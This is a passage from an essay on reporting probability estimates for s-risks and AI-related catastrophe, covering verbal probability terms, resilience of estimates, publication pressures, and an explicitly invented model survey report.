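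Paul Christiano was much more dismissive of his own 10% estimate for the value lost through a failure to align AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he said he had made up the 10%, and later called all the numbers he was giving "very made up". He also said he sometimes anchors on his own earlier answers.

This kind of warning discourages readers from treating a guess as a measurement, but it doesn't show how wrong the guess might be. Christiano was more helpful when he said that the figure was below 50%, and above 10% if advanced AI arrives soon. A warning also works only if it appears with the number. Aird did this well by recording Christiano's caveats in the same row of the database as the estimate.

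The database also shows why the exact quantity matters. Ord's and Christiano's entries for AI are both about 10%, but Ord estimated the probability of a catastrophe, while Christiano estimated a loss of expected value. If an s-risk would be ten times as bad as a good future is good, a 1% chance of it replacing that future reduces expected value by 11%. A reader who mistook the 11% for a probability would think the s-risk was eleven times as likely as it is.

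The Center for Reducing Suffering avoids these problems by giving no number and arguing only that the probability isn't negligible. This leaves readers no figure to anchor on, and those who accept Narayanan and Kapoor's critique may consider it the most honest option.

The center's phrase "not negligible" covers probabilities several orders of magnitude apart. The center also asks for s-risks to receive "proportional moral weight", which nobody can work out without at least a rough probability. The center could say, for example, that it considers any estimate below 1 in 10,000 too low and has no firm view above that. This would give critics a specific claim to dispute without requiring the center to invent a precise estimate.

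### Words and numbers

When a report uses a word such as "unlikely" instead of a number, readers supply their own number. In *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which combines the results of several earlier studies, people took "unlikely" to mean about 20% on average and "very unlikely" about 12%. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, the average for "rare" was 10%. If an s-risk report used "very unlikely" for a probability of 0.4%, a typical reader would overestimate it by a factor of about 30.

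These averages hide a lot of disagreement. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. But "possible" was the notable exception in a synthesis of 20 studies, described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which found broad agreement between different populations about most of the 52 expressions it covered. Two populations can still have the same average even if their members disagree. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that each person uses these words fairly consistently, but that people differ substantially from one another. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%.

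The event being described also affects how people interpret a probability word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that people assign a lower probability to the same phrase for rarer kinds of events, and a higher one when the consequences are more severe. An s-risk would be both unprecedented and extremely severe, so these effects would push in opposite directions, and nobody seems to have tested which is stronger.

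Some readers treat "unlikely" as "never". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people associated "unlikely" with outcomes that had never occurred. Adding a number after the word, as in "unlikely (20% chance)", didn't solve the problem. Putting the number first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)", led to answers spread fairly evenly above and below the correct one.

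The number should also be in the sentence itself. Organisations often define their terms in a separate table, but *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that people often ignore such guidelines. A standard vocabulary may also lack suitable words for s-risks. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) explains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for anything from 0% to 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0% to 1%. The highest and lowest s-risk figures derived from the forum commenter's ratio, 1 in 200 and 1 in 200,000, would both be "exceptionally unlikely".

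### Likelihood, confidence and resilience

The IPCC uses one set of terms for how probable something is and another for how confident its authors are in the finding. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Beard and colleagues recommend this separation for existential risk research, where experts have tended to give precise estimates and then hedge them with vague language.

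An estimate is resilient if more thought or evidence would hardly change it. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), Gregory Lewis compares two estimates of 50%. You can be very confident that a coin has about a 50% chance of landing heads. You might also say 50% if someone asked whether it is currently before noon in a town you had never heard of, but a few seconds of searching would move your answer almost to 0% or 100%.

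Lewis argues that people should give their exact best guess and say how resilient it is. One of his examples is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan, which he would expect to change by 6 percentage points after another five hours of work. He objects to rounding the 12% to 10% to show doubt, because rounding discards information and makes any later calculation less accurate. For example, three steps with a probability of 14% each multiply to about 0.27%, but rounding each step to 10% first gives 0.1%.

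Some evidence from short-run forecasting supports him. Superforecasters' answers became significantly less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 10%, and even mediocre forecasters' answers became less accurate when researchers sorted them into seven broad groups. This doesn't prove that anyone can distinguish 0.4% from 0.5% for an s-risk. A precise figure can also mislead, since a listener may assume that anyone who says "12.4%" must be an expert. The statement of resilience has to be prominent enough to correct that impression.

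Ranges are more common than statements of resilience, but they are ambiguous. "Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000" could describe the lowest and highest answers in a survey, one person's guess at what a better-informed panel would say, or an imprecise credence with no best guess inside it. Readers who want a single figure will choose their own, such as the ordinary midpoint (about 1 in 2,000) or the midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 1 in 32,000). A report that gives a range should therefore explain what the range represents and include a best guess if there is one.

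When the possible changes are large, a resilience statement can contradict the estimate in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster says 0.4% but thinks that another week of research would be equally likely to move the estimate to 4% or 0.04%. The average of those is about 2%, so the forecaster should already be saying 2%. To justify 0.4%, they would have to consider the tenfold fall ten times as likely as the tenfold rise. They can still say "It could be ten times higher or lower" as a rough description, as long as they don't imply that both changes are equally likely.

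Nobody expects to learn the true probability of an s-risk, so it makes more sense to predict how much the estimate would change after more work than how far it is from the truth. An organiser can check some of these predictions. For example, if respondents say their answers would usually stay within a factor of three after a week of reading, the organiser can give them the reading and ask again.

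### Pressures on people who publish

When a harm is enormous, a small change in its probability greatly changes the expected harm. Suppose a survey gives 0.4% for an s-risk with 10^15 victims. An advocate who rounds this up to 1% adds 6 trillion expected victims, about the number of animals killed in 86 years of meat production at the 2020 rate. A sceptic who rounds it down to zero removes all the expected harm, and both could describe the change as simplification.

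Advocates don't always exaggerate risks. Beard and colleagues report that Martin Hellman, who estimated the probability of nuclear war, openly chose his evidence to avoid appearing "alarmist". A reader who lowered Hellman's estimate on the assumption that campaigners exaggerate would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

Experts may also refuse to be associated with any figure. In another case Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They initially disputed that this could happen. After Manheim asked them to imagine what properties such a disease would need, they gave useful answers with reasonable consensus, but were still unwilling to be quoted. S-risks sound stranger than pandemics, so organisers should expect the same reluctance and offer to publish answers without names.

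Careful reporting may not make an estimate more persuasive. Beard and colleagues suspect that people respond at least as well to overconfident results from a few "experts" as to those from a large, well-designed survey that include the uncertainty. They also observe that it often seems easier to win agreement for one famous person's judgment than for a collective judgment that includes that person's view.

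An organiser can limit some of these pressures by writing the analysis plan before seeing any answers and promising to publish whatever the result. Otherwise, a group that expected 5% and got 0.001% might call the survey a pilot and not publish it, and the published record would contain only the alarming results.

Publishing an estimate can also distress people. A reader who is already anxious may take "not negligible" to mean "likely", especially after several paragraphs about torment. The report should define the event without vivid scenes. It should also state the time horizon beside the probability, so that readers don't mistake a small chance over two centuries for a forecast about their own lives.

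### A model report

The following report describes an invented survey that used the farm-year question.

> In March 2027, the organisers invited all 240 people who had published on digital minds or global catastrophes in twelve named journals since 2022, and offered each $200. Ninety-six took part, including 31 who had already seen a published s-risk estimate. They judged how likely it is that human actions, or systems people build, will cause more than 10 trillion farm-years of suffering between 2027 and the end of 2200. One farm-year is the total suffering of all animals in factory farms in 2025. Participants were asked to allow for efforts at prevention and not to subtract happiness. Eleven people answered "don't know". The median of the other 85 answers was 0.05%, and the middle half were between 0.001% and 0.8%. Seven people answered "impossible", which the organisers counted as zero.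 The median was 0.2% among people who answered in percentages and 0.01% among those who answered as "1 in X". The mean was 1.2%, about three quarters of which came from six answers of 10% or more. People who gave high answers mostly cited indifference to digital minds, and those who gave low answers mostly cited doubt that computers can suffer. When respondents answered again three weeks later, a typical estimate had changed by a factor of four. The median would fall to 0.03% if a law protecting AI systems for their own sake were in force by 2030. Of the 144 people who declined, 50 answered one follow-up question, and 35 of those put the probability below 1 in 10,000. The organisers did not ask how far above the threshold the suffering might go. All answers are available without names.

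A newspaper could take the mean instead of the median, leave out the date and the disagreement, and forget that much of the suffering might happen to digital minds or on other planets:

> **Scientists see 1 in 80 chance of hell on Earth**
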